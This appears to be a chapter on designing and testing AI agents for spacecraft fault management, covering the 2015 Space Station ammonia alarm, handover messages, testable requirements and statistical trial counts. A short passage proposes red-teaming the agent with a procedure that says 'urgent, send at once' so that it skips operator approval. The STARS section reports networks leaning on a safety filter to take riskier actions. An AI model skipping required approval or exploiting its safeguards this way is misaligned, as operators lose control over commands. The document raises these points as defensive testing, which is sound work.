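Independent checks are hard to achieve. *Enhancing Future Commercial Space Stations* (Chen, Walker and Williams, 2025) reports that the American smoke detection software on the Space Station requires three consecutive readings above its threshold before it announces a fire. This filters out brief spikes, but a sensor stuck high would still cause a false alarm. A good second check uses a different sensor and a different computer, and preferably measures a different physical effect.

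The threshold for calling people should also depend on how common novel situations are and how much time remains. On a new vehicle, or just after a major repair, perhaps 1 situation in 100 is novel. The same detector's first alarms are then right 32% of the time, so the agent can call sooner. It should also call sooner when time is short. If people need all the remaining time, the agent should call them at once and check the alarm while they prepare.

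### The Space Station's ammonia alarm

In 2015 the Space Station's crew evacuated its American segment for most of a day because of a misleading reading. Water collects heat from the equipment inside the station and transfers it through heat exchangers to ammonia, which carries it to the radiators outside. If an exchanger cracks, toxic ammonia can get into the water and then into the cabin.

On January 14, the measured volume in one water loop's accumulator, a tank that absorbs changes in the amount of liquid, jumped by 15 percentage points. This triggered the toxic atmosphere alarm, according to *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert* (Harding, 2015). Two seconds later, three cards failed in the computer unit that supplied the reading, and controllers could no longer see the volume.

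In a book excerpt in NASA's *New Book Offers Inside Look at Station Flight Controllers*, flight directors recount that software turned off the fans and closed the vents between modules. The crew moved to the Russian segment, which has no ammonia systems, and shut the hatch. They found no ammonia there, and the controllers did not see the other signs they expected from a real leak.

The controllers later let the crew back in, but then the cabin pressure rose, which seemed to confirm a leak, and the crew had to leave again. Harding reports that the response to the alarm had caused the rise, mainly by stopping the ventilation. Only one instrument in the American segment could have measured ammonia while the crew were locked out, and nobody had plugged it in.

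The controllers restarted the computer unit, and the volume reading returned to normal. The crew went back in wearing masks about ten hours after the alarm and found clean air (NASA, *ISS Daily Summary Report*, 2015). The next day, half of the electrical loads in three modules were still off (NASA, *ISS Daily Summary Report*, January 15, 2015). NASA (2015) announced the following week that the cooling systems had fully recovered. A NASA spokesman said it was the third evacuation over a false ammonia alarm in more than 15 years (Kramer, *Astronauts find no leak in US module of space station*, 2015).

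The evacuation was still the right decision, because a real leak could have killed the crew before anyone had checked the data. Checking the alarm afterwards was harder. The alarm and the reading that could have disproved it depended on the same computer unit, so its failure removed the easiest check.

The response would have raised the pressure even without a leak, so the rise should have changed the controllers' estimate of the probability of a leak very little. Before an agent makes equipment safe, it should predict how its own action will change the readings so that it doesn't mistake those changes for confirmation of the suspected fault.

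### A triage system for the same alarm

A crew on the way to Mars would have to investigate such an alarm without waiting for Houston. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, October 2026) presents a design for this. A language-model agent, the orchestrator, talks with the crew and proposes what to find out next. Conventional software keeps the official record, ranks possible explanations for the alarm and checks every request against the agent's authority.

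The orchestrator may choose information-gathering actions from a fixed list, subject to checks. Actions that change the vehicle require the crew's approval, except for safety responses that the team approved in advance. When nobody is on board, only reversible actions with prior authorization can run automatically. The orchestrator alone can't declare a problem solved.

The record shows whether a robot measured the air and found no ammonia, tried to measure it and failed, or never tried. This safeguard is valuable because a language model summarizing a long conversation could turn any of the three into "no ammonia found".

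For the ammonia alarm, the researchers describe these steps:

1. Software isolates the ventilation. The orchestrator sends the crew to a safe area and asks them to confirm that everyone is there.
2. It asks whether anyone noticed irritation, haze, droplets or unusual noise.
3. The diagnostic software ranks three explanations: a real leak, a false reading, and another cooling fault. If nobody noticed anything, a leak becomes less likely, but the crew stay isolated.
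4. A free-flying robot inside the closed module inspects the heat exchanger with a camera, a thermal imager and an ammonia sensor.
5. The robot finds nothing, and the local computer unit shows inconsistent data. A false reading is now the leading explanation.
6. With the crew's approval, software restarts the unit and the alarm clears. The module stays closed until an independent measurement shows that its air is safe.

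In the second scenario, a power connection at a crewed lunar base is overheating and its voltage is unstable. Remote readings can't show whether the cause is a bad connector, a damaged cable or a fault in the equipment at either end. A robot finds a hot, partly seated connector with lunar dust in it and sees that the cable next to it is normal. The crew can then isolate the connection, reroute the power, approve a robotic repair or schedule a manual one.

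Lopez-Francos and colleagues have tried only the ammonia scenario. A small tabletop robot spoke with the crew, and a wheeled robot drove to a mock equipment rack and photographed it. The spacecraft telemetry and the ammonia reading were simulated. The system completed the sequence from the alarm to the approved restart. The researchers say this shows that the parts work together, but not that the system improves diagnosis or human performance. They have not yet tested it with missing, delayed or conflicting evidence.

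The demonstration also began with the true cause on the list of explanations, so it covers misleading sensors but not a fault missing from the agent's models. A harder test would leave the true cause off the list, or add the rise in cabin pressure that misled the controllers in 2015.

### Handing over while there is still time

An agent that compensates for a fault can use up the time the team has to fix it without anyone noticing. Suppose a cooling pump normally runs at 60% of its top speed. Something starts to obstruct the flow, and the agent has to raise the speed by 5 percentage points a day to keep the loop cool. After eight days the pump is at 100%, and the equipment overheats six hours later.

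If the agent calls for help only when the pump reaches its limit, people have six hours. Since an answer from Earth took about five hours in the earlier example, this leaves about one hour for the repair. If the agent calls when the speed passes 70%, they have more than six days.

Late transfers fail for other reasons too. The person taking over has to learn the history while the situation worsens, and may be out of practice. The agent's compensation can also stop when it hands over control. If the pump then returns to its default of 60%, cooling drops suddenly and the person faces a worse problem than the agent did.

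The agent should warn people early and keep controlling the pump while they study the problem. It should transfer one task at a time, leave the last settings in place, and wait for a named person to confirm before giving up control. Station crews follow a similar order in emergencies, which Tobias and McMillan summarize as "Warn, Gather, Work".

A handover message for the pump could look like this:

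| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Seen | Pump A needs 70% speed to keep the loop at 4 °C. Two days ago it needed 60%. Two separate temperature sensors agree. |
| Tried | Restarted the pump at 09:00 and switched to the spare filter at 11:00. Neither helped. |
| Ruled out | A clogged main filter, because the spare made no difference |
| Still possible | A worn bearing, gas in the loop, or a cause missing from the agent's models |
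| Still running | The agent is adjusting pump A, up to 85%, and has stopped trying repairs. |
| Time left | 6 days until full speed at the current rate, or 3 if the rate doubles |
| Decision needed | By noon tomorrow, the thermal controller decides whether to switch to pump B or keep A running for tests. Without an answer, the agent keeps A running and calls the flight director. |

If someone later finds that the valve to the spare filter never opened, the team can see from the evidence under "ruled out" that a clogged filter is possible again.

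For the time left, the Space Station offers a good model. During an air leak, the crew calculate the reserve time, which is how long the cabin pressure will take to fall to 490 mmHg, where some key equipment stops working:

reserve time = (pressure / rate of loss) × ln(pressure / 490)

At 760 mmHg and a loss of 5 mmHg per minute, this gives:

(760 / 5) × ln(760 / 490) = 67 minutes

The crew stop searching for the leak when ten minutes remain so that they can retreat to a safe place, which leaves 57 minutes for the search. They also recalculate the reserve time whenever they close a hatch. If the leak is in the half of the station where they are working, closing off the other half doubles the rate of pressure loss and cuts the reserve time to about 33 minutes. An agent should likewise update the time left after every action and subtract the time people need to reach safety.

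### Choosing whom to ask

A good message is of little use if it wakes someone who can't help. For McGuire, Furlong and colleagues (2018), in *Failure is Not an Option*, the problem was how a robot on Mars that gets stuck should choose between astronauts and controllers on Earth. They used a contextual bandit, a program that learns from experience which choice works best under which conditions. It estimates the result of asking each person as the sum of two parts:

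expected result = effect of shared conditions + effect of this person's condition

Shared conditions include the light outside, while a person's condition includes stress and hours awake. After each request, the program compares its estimate with the actual result, which is the benefit of the help divided by its cost. In the simulation, a request cost between 1 and 10 points, with another 10 added if the helper was outside in a spacesuit or another 100 if the helper was asleep.

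The program needed 465 requests with two astronauts and two controllers, and 670 with ten of each, before it clearly did better than the best fixed assignment of one helper to each type of task. In one run, it woke a sleeping astronaut early on and later asked the same person at a better time.

*Everybody Needs Somebody Sometimes* (McGuire, Furlong and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison with data from 17 people. Each person helped simulated robots with 150 tasks, such as steering a rover or gripping an object, while handling distracting messages and keeping a tank at the right level. The researchers then assembled teams of three to six from the recordings. The learning program again did better than random choice and the best fixed assignment, but by much less. The choice of method explained about 5% of the variation in results, compared with 65% or more in the earlier simulation.

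This approach suits routine requests but not serious anomalies, because a crew with one or two a year will never give the program hundreds of examples. McGuire and colleagues also assume that a poor choice of helper won't end the mission. For an emergency, a fixed list of responsible people and their backups is safer. The agent can still consider who is asleep or outside, provided it ignores the disruption to them when time is short.

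A person's usefulness also changes during a long mission. *Human-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Fault Recovery Using Contextual Gaussian Processes* (McGuire, Furlong and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to helpers whose performance changes. A program that always picks the current best helper could worsen these changes by overloading one person while the others lose practice.

### Sample requirements (author's own)

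The numbers are illustrative.

1. In a simulation with 30,000 ordinary situations and 30 faults that are missing from the agent's models, the agent shall call a person about at least 27 of the faults and make no more than 15 unnecessary calls.
2. In 50 simulated faults for which every listed repair fails, the agent shall try no repair more than three times and shall hand over while at least half of the time to effect remains. From the message alone, a controller new to the problem shall state within 3 minutes what the agent tried, what is still running, how much time is left and what to decide.
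3. In 40 simulated false alarms, one faulty computer unit shall supply the alarm, and the agent's own safety response shall cause a change that seems to confirm it. The agent shall keep the crew isolated, but shall report the danger as neither confirmed nor over until it has an independent measurement.

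## Writing and testing the requirements

The requirement "The agent shall keep operators informed" is too vague to test. A developer could claim that a log file nobody reads satisfies it, while a flight controller who missed a valve change could insist that the agent had failed. A testable requirement avoids this dispute by specifying the trigger, the agent's response, the recipient, the time limit, the conditions, and the measure used to decide whether the agent passes.

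### From a vague sentence to a test

The team starts with the need behind the sentence. Suppose engineers are investigating a cooling loop that is too cold. If the agent changed a valve without their knowledge, the change would mislead them. They therefore need to know what the agent changes in the equipment they are investigating, which is a much narrower need than being "informed".

| Part | Question | Answer for this need |
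|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What starts the clock? | The agent changes a setting in a subsystem with an open anomaly |
| Response | What must the agent do? | Send a notice with the equipment, the old and new settings, and the reason |
| Recipient | Who needs it? | The flight controller for that subsystem and the leader of Team 4 |
| Time limit | How soon? | Within 30 seconds of the command |
| Condition | In what circumstances? | At any hour, with up to 20 other messages waiting, and after a lost link |
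| Measure | What counts as a pass? | No missing, late or wrong notice in 299 independent trials |

The finished requirement (author's own, with illustrative numbers) is:

> When the agent changes a setting in a subsystem with an open anomaly, a notice shall appear on the displays of that subsystem's flight controller and the leader of Team 4 within 30 seconds. The notice shall state the equipment, the old and new settings, and the reason. This applies at any hour and with up to 20 other messages waiting. If the link is down, the 30 seconds start when it returns. In 299 independent simulated trials, no notice shall be missing, late or wrong.

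To test this requirement, the team runs a simulator with an open anomaly in the cooling loop. In each trial, testers give the agent a reason to change something, such as a rise in the heat load, and pick the device and the moment at random. They cut the link in a third of the trials and fill the message queue in another third. Software outside the agent records every command, along with every notice shown on the two displays, and compares the commands with the notices.

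Planning the test can expose a flaw in the requirement. If an agent must report every change it makes, a heater that it switches on or off every two minutes would produce 720 notices a day. A better requirement would let the agent group repeated changes into one notice with a running count, and would require a new notice when the rate changes by, say, 20%. If the team exempted routine switching instead, an agent that topped up a leaking tank more and more often would never have to report it.

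The agent would also pass if nobody were there to read the notices, so the requirement needs a second measure that involves people. For example, 20 controllers who are busy with another task could each receive one notice, then explain what changed and whether it affects their investigation.

### What each party needs from the other

Teams can find needs like this systematically. *Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, argues that designers should start with interdependence, the ways in which one party's work depends on another's. According to the paper, most work on adjustable autonomy and mixed initiative, including Myers and Morley's language for guiding agents, starts instead with the machine's autonomy and asks which tasks the machine can take over or how much freedom it should have.

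They compare the agent to a musician who plays the same piece alone and then in a duet. The notes are the same, but the duet also requires her to listen and adjust. Likewise, an agent that can run a leak test alone may not be equipped to run one with a flight controller.

Johnson and colleagues set three minimum requirements for an agent in joint work. It must be aware of the interdependence, take it into account, and have the capabilities to support it. Those capabilities come in pairs: if a controller needs the agent's status, the agent must be able to report it. In later work, the researchers examined what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct. For the nitrogen leak test, the answers might be:

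| | The controller must be able to | The agent must be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | See whether the agent has refilled the tank | Learn that someone has turned a valve by hand |
| Predict | Foresee what would make the agent abort the test | Know when the controller expects to finish |
| Direct | Start, hold and end the test | Ask her to postpone it if the crew need nitrogen |

Each entry creates a requirement for the other party. The controller must see refills, so the agent has to report them. The agent has no sensor on the hand valve, so the crew's procedure has to include telling the agent about it. A designer who asked only what the agent can do by itself would probably miss the second requirement, since nothing is wrong with the agent.

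The argument for coactive design is conceptual. A table like this contains only the dependencies its writers thought of, and testing the software with real users can reveal others.

### Requirements from prototypes

Malin and her team at Johnson Space Center built prototypes partly to discover requirements. They inspected the prototypes, evaluated them with users, and used them in real operations. Operational use was valuable because a new tool changes how people do their jobs, which creates new needs. For instance, the console logger let controllers save phrases they typed often. Phrases that many people reused became candidates for the permanent menu, so the developers learned what users wanted without asking them.

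Another prototype, WorkIT, helped teams share information and track who had agreed to do what. It was tried in June 2003 during the NEEMO-5 mission, when a NASA crew lived in the Aquarius undersea laboratory off Key Largo, Florida, to practice for long stays in space. About ten people supported the crew from Johnson and from Florida. They used WorkIT mainly for issues that required someone to act, although the developers had not designed it for this group.

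The developers videotaped a training session, which produced extensive feedback, and then interviewed and observed three users during the mission. The users found WorkIT easy to use even without the tutorial and felt that it reduced their work. This is weak evidence of a benefit because the developers themselves collected the three users' impressions, and nobody counted forgotten actions. WorkIT also took no actions on a spacecraft. But the trial did show that people outside the intended group could use the tool in a real operation.

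A prototype can't replace a written specification. Malin warns that prototypes are incomplete and "messy under the hood", and that early design choices can make some requirements impossible to build. Her team therefore planned to write down each requirement with its reason, keep the requirements separate from design choices, and include a wish list for the next version. For example, a menu of common log entries is a design choice. The requirement behind it might be that a controller can log a routine event in 10 seconds without looking up a document number, which another developer could achieve without a menu.

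Prototyping and analysis tend to find different problems. A week with a prototype would probably reveal the heater's 720 notices, which analysis may overlook. Analysis can cover emergencies even if none occurs that week.

### Looking for gaps

After collecting its requirements, a team can compare them with requirements others have written. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into six categories with 21 subcategories. Five experts reviewed the taxonomy, and the researchers then tested it on 448 requirements from 19 other sources in fields such as aviation, healthcare and manufacturing. Of these, 412 fit an existing subcategory.

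Two of coactive design's three questions have obvious places in the taxonomy. What people must observe belongs mostly under information sharing, and what they must direct under control and coordination. The third, what they must predict, is split between status reports, which may include a forecast, and general system capabilities. Mavridou and colleagues concede that their taxonomy does not fully represent the need to anticipate when authority will pass from one party to another. Many of the requirements from Malin's prototypes, such as quick entry and easy searching, would fall under interface design.

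The counts show which needs the sources neglect:

| Need | Subcategory | First collection (361) | Second collection (448) |
|---|---|---|---|
| See what the agent is doing | System status visibility | 35 | 40 |
| Tell the agent about people and their priorities | Human status visibility | 5 | 14 |
| Restart it after a stop | System initiation | 4 | 3 |
| Override it or shut it down | Override and shut-down | 11 | 4 |
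| Recover from a failure | Failure recovery | 11 | 1 |
| Learn that a problem is beyond it | Decision aid limitation | 3 | 0 |

The last four rows account for 29 requirements (8%) in the first collection but only 8 (less than 2%) in the second. Of the 61 aerospace requirements in the second collection, one concerned overrides and none concerned the other three needs. Mavridou and colleagues call this a genuine gap in specifications.

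Part of the gap may come from the choice of sources. The second collection relied heavily on papers from one research conference, while the first included standards from NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and ISO, whose writers have more reason to think about failures. The researchers also excluded 375 of 823 candidate statements, many because they described a robot working alone, and some of those excluded could have covered restarting. Even so, a team with 40 requirements for status displays and none for restarting the agent should assume it has missed some requirements.

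For crewed spacecraft, the main standard to check is Volume 2 of NASA-STD-3001, which covers human factors and the crew's environment. NASA (2026) approved the current version, revision F, on July 14. The section on automated and robotic systems has 14 clauses, which replaced ten older ones in September 2023. The document's history lists no material changes to these clauses since then, but it lists changes to three clauses on alerts in revision F, so a team that wrote its alert requirements from revision E should recheck those requirements.

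Mavridou and colleagues based their taxonomy largely on this standard. The clauses they quote require automated systems to report their current and projected states, including the uncertainty, and to notify the operator when the mode of a safety-critical operation changes. The systems must also let people change the configuration within safe limits and record data for both the crew and the ground. Decision aids must explain their advice and tell the operator when a problem is "beyond the aid's capability".

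That last clause specifies a trigger, a response and a recipient, but no time limit, condition or measure. An agent that took three days to report that it could not do the task could arguably comply. The same volume is much more exact elsewhere. It requires an alarm to stay below 95 decibels (A-weighted) at the intended listener's operating position, which anyone with a sound meter can check.

The difference is reasonable, because a safe sound level is much the same on every vehicle, but the time a crew has to respond varies. Each program therefore has to add its own numbers to the automation clauses. For an agent on the way to Mars, "beyond the aid's capability" could become "within 10 minutes of the third failed repair, and with at least half of the time to effect remaining".

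### Checking the design before the software runs

The cheapest tests use a model of the design. NASA has tried this for fault management on HelioSwarm, a mission to study turbulence in the solar wind with a hub and eight small satellites. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* explains that engineers often add fault management only after designing the working system. Different specialists then keep separate models, which may give inconsistent results.

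The software company Qualtech Systems instead described HelioSwarm's subsystems and main requirements in SysML v2, a standard language for modeling designs. The company's tools translated that description into a model of how component failures spread. Mission designers used this model to generate tables of failures and their effects, fault trees, and advice on where to put sensors.

The demonstration used early design information. NASA does not report how many faults the tools found or missed, or compare the results with a manual analysis. People testing an agent can still use such a model as a first list of faults to inject. It can also show them which faults produce identical sensor readings, so they know when the agent should report that either fault is possible instead of choosing one.

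A model checker tries every sequence of events in a simplified model and looks for one that breaks a rule, such as "two people never control the same pump". It could expose a deadlock like Remote Agent's because it tries every order in which the threads can run. Tech Briefs' *Formal Validation of Model-Based Fault Management Design Solutions* describes work for JPL on checking models of fault protection this way, which could reduce cost and risk.

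The number of possible combinations makes testing difficult. Ten valves that can each be open or closed, and an agent with four modes, give 2¹⁰ × 4 = 4,096 combinations. Forty valves with the same agent give more than 4 trillion. Engineers therefore leave out some detail, and they miss any fault that depends on it.

Neural networks are even harder to verify. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes the US Air Force Research Laboratory's three-year STARS program, which trained networks to steer satellites around another spacecraft and inspect it. With researchers at Stanford, the team proved that a spacecraft steered by one network would always dock from any starting point in a bounded region and would never hit its target too fast. But the network steered in only two dimensions, and Hobbs and colleagues note that such proofs work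 only for small, fairly simple systems. Large language models are far too large and complex for these proofs, so their testers have to rely on trials.

### Injecting faults in simulation

In *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations* (2025), Campanelli and Hiebl of the German Aerospace Center connected language-model agents to NOS3, NASA's simulator for small satellites. NOS3 runs flight software and mission control software with simulated hardware. The agents used freely available models that can run on an organization's own computers, such as Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3.

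One agent compared telemetry with fixed limits, a second wrote summaries, and a third diagnosed problems and proposed commands. The test scenario went like this:

1. An operator cut the output of a solar panel, for example to half.
2. The battery fell to 23.5 volts, below its limit of 24, and the monitoring agent raised an alert.
3. The operator asked for a diagnosis. The third agent saw that the solar array's voltage was low although the satellite was in sunlight. It looked up the written procedure, suggested that a panel had degraded, and recommended switching off nonessential equipment.
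4. At the operator's request, it proposed the exact command and gave its reason. The operator clicked "Confirm".
5. The equipment switched off, and the battery drained more slowly.

This shows that the parts can work together, but it covers only a single fault with a written remedy. Campanelli and Hiebl report no success rate or response time and leave such measures to future work. In its published reasoning, the agent also gives "the recently simulated panel degradation" as the cause, so either it had information about the injected fault or the example is an illustration rather than a recording. In a fair test, nothing the agent can read, including file names and the simulator's log, may reveal the fault.

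The confirmation step needs its own test. The agent used one tool to ask the operator for approval and another to send the command, and its instructions were to ask first. Testers should try to make it skip the question, for instance with a procedure that contains the words "urgent, send at once". A sending tool that rejects any command without a recorded approval is safer than relying on the agent's instructions.

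A good set of test faults includes more than broken parts. Malin's simulator of life support equipment could make a component stick, wear out gradually or respond late. It could also add a leak, put random errors into a measurement, send fluid the wrong way, or let a local problem spread through the whole system. It saved cases and replayed them, so testers could give a corrected agent the same problem again. In *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments*, Fesq, Sternberg and colleagues (2025) at JPL combined faults with motion by joining a model-based fault detector to a simulation of a spacecraft's dynamics.

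Testers should also find out how much the agent relies on its safeguards. In STARS, a filter checked every command from the neural network, let safe ones through and changed unsafe ones. One version changed them as little as possible. Suppose the speed limit at 100 meters is 0.4 meters per second. If the network's command would bring the satellite to 0.5, the filter reduces the thrust so that the satellite reaches only 0.4.

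Hobbs and colleagues found that networks trained with such a filter could come to depend on it. Unless the training penalized them for each intervention, they flew into riskier situations and relied on the filter to correct them. A test may therefore report "no limit violated" even if the filter intervened hundreds of times. The test record should include the number of interventions, and some simulated trials should run with the filter off.

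### Exercises with real shifts

Simulation of the agent alone can't show whether people will understand it. STARS has an operator interface for this purpose, but so far it is only a prototype with mock-up screens. Operators can rank the safety limits by dragging tiles, change their values, switch them on or off, and open a help card that explains each one. A timeline shows when the filter intervened and why. The team also wanted operators to change the weights of the mission's goals during flight, but the method was not ready, so operators instead choose among networks trained with different priorities.

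The designers consulted members of the US Space Force but left studies of operators' performance with the interface to future work. Their goal is for operators to understand what the system commanded, why it did so, and what it is likely to do next. To test this, an observer could pause an exercise, hide the screens, ask the operators these three questions, and compare their answers with the log.

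The interface also suggests a disruption to include. If an operator switches off a limit for a test, the next shift may not notice. An exercise should therefore last through at least two real shift handovers, with events such as these:

- One limit is off when the second shift arrives.
- A specialist leaves for a meeting just before the agent needs her.
- A pager has a dead battery, and the link fails during an alert.
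- A false clue supports the wrong diagnosis until the third shift.

Half of the teams can work with the agent and half with the existing tools. Observers then count the harmful actions, the facts lost in each handover, and the hours each team takes to find the cause. Neither JPL's three-day study with mock-ups of planning tools nor Malin's trial of the logger made this comparison.

### Silent running and limited authority

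Next, the agent runs beside the real team, with live telemetry but in observe-only mode. At first the controllers should not see its proposals, because they might copy them and make the agent look better than it is. Reviewers later examine every disagreement between the agent and the controllers, since sometimes the agent will be right.

Live data contain noise, delays and odd habits that simulators leave out. But silent running reveals little about serious anomalies because they are rare. At the Space Station's average of 1.7 significant anomalies a year, the chance that a six-month trial meets none is:

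e^(−1.7 × 0.5) = 0.43

The trial also cannot show what would have happened if the agent had acted. If the agent would have closed a valve but the team left it open, everything that follows depends on the team's choice.

The agent then receives authority over one reversible action, at a quiet time, with someone ready to take over. Perseverance's planner started similarly, with half an hour of dummy activities. The team should decide beforehand what would end the trial. For example, a single command outside the agent's authority could return it to silent running, while a late report might only extend the trial.

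### How many trials

Sixty trials without a failure may sound convincing. But if the agent's true failure rate were 4.9%, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 60. The highest failure rate that remains plausible after n trials without a failure, at 95% confidence, is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

- 20 trials: 13.9%
- 60 trials: 4.9%
- 299 trials: just under 1%

The last figure is the basis for the roughly 300 trials per action recommended earlier. If the team wants to allow one failure and still show a failure rate below 1%, it needs 473 trials and has to choose that number before starting.

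The test can also reject agents that meet the 1% limit. An agent that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 74% chance of passing all 299, and one that fails once in 200 has only a 22% chance.

This makes it tempting to repeat a failed test. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test, but a 40% chance of passing at least once if the team runs the whole test up to ten times. The team should therefore record every attempt and, after a failure, correct the problem before trying again.

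The formula also assumes independent trials. Suppose testers run 30 scenarios ten times each. If the agent always reacts the same way to the same scenario, the 300 runs contain only as much information as 30, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Testers should vary the fault, its timing, the equipment's condition and the other work in progress. Repeating one scenario is still useful for checking whether a language-model agent changes its answer.

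### Faults nobody thought to inject

Both results, 4.9% and 1%, apply only to the kinds of situations from which the testers drew their trials. Suppose their list covers 90% of the faults that will occur in flight. The agent passes all 299 trials, so it fails on fewer than 1% of the listed faults. The trials provide no information about the rest, so in the worst case its overall failure rate is:

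0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

Ten thousand more trials from the same list would reduce the first part almost to zero and leave the second at 10%.

The missing faults may not be equipment failures. A list generated from a hardware model, like HelioSwarm's, could have omitted all four Earth Observing-1 anomalies described earlier.

A team can estimate how incomplete its list of faults is by asking people who have not seen it to write their own from past anomaly reports. If 6 of their 40 faults are new, the original list may be missing about 15% of the faults such people can think of. The team should add those six and keep a few others secret for the final test. The list will still omit faults that nobody has imagined, so the agent also needs limits that apply whatever the cause, such as a minimum battery charge that separate software enforces.

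Exercises with people produce some events that no tester planned. Controllers misread messages, invent shortcuts, and learn to ignore alerts that are usually false. In the water lab at Johnson, a test of the alert software alone would have counted the page as a success, even though nobody received it.

People can also make up for an agent's weaknesses. An experienced controller may notice that a diagnosis makes no sense and save the spacecraft from a fault that nobody had listed. An exercise can show whether the agent gives her enough information and time to do so, particularly if the testers include a fault they know the agent will misdiagnose.

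The number of such exercises will always be small. If 12 teams each handle 25 alerts, the sample size for questions about teamwork is closer to 12 than to 300, because each team's members share habits. Even if all 12 teams succeed, up to 22% of similar teams might fail. Exercises are therefore more useful for finding problems than for proving that few remain, and they should be repeated after each correction with different people and new faults.
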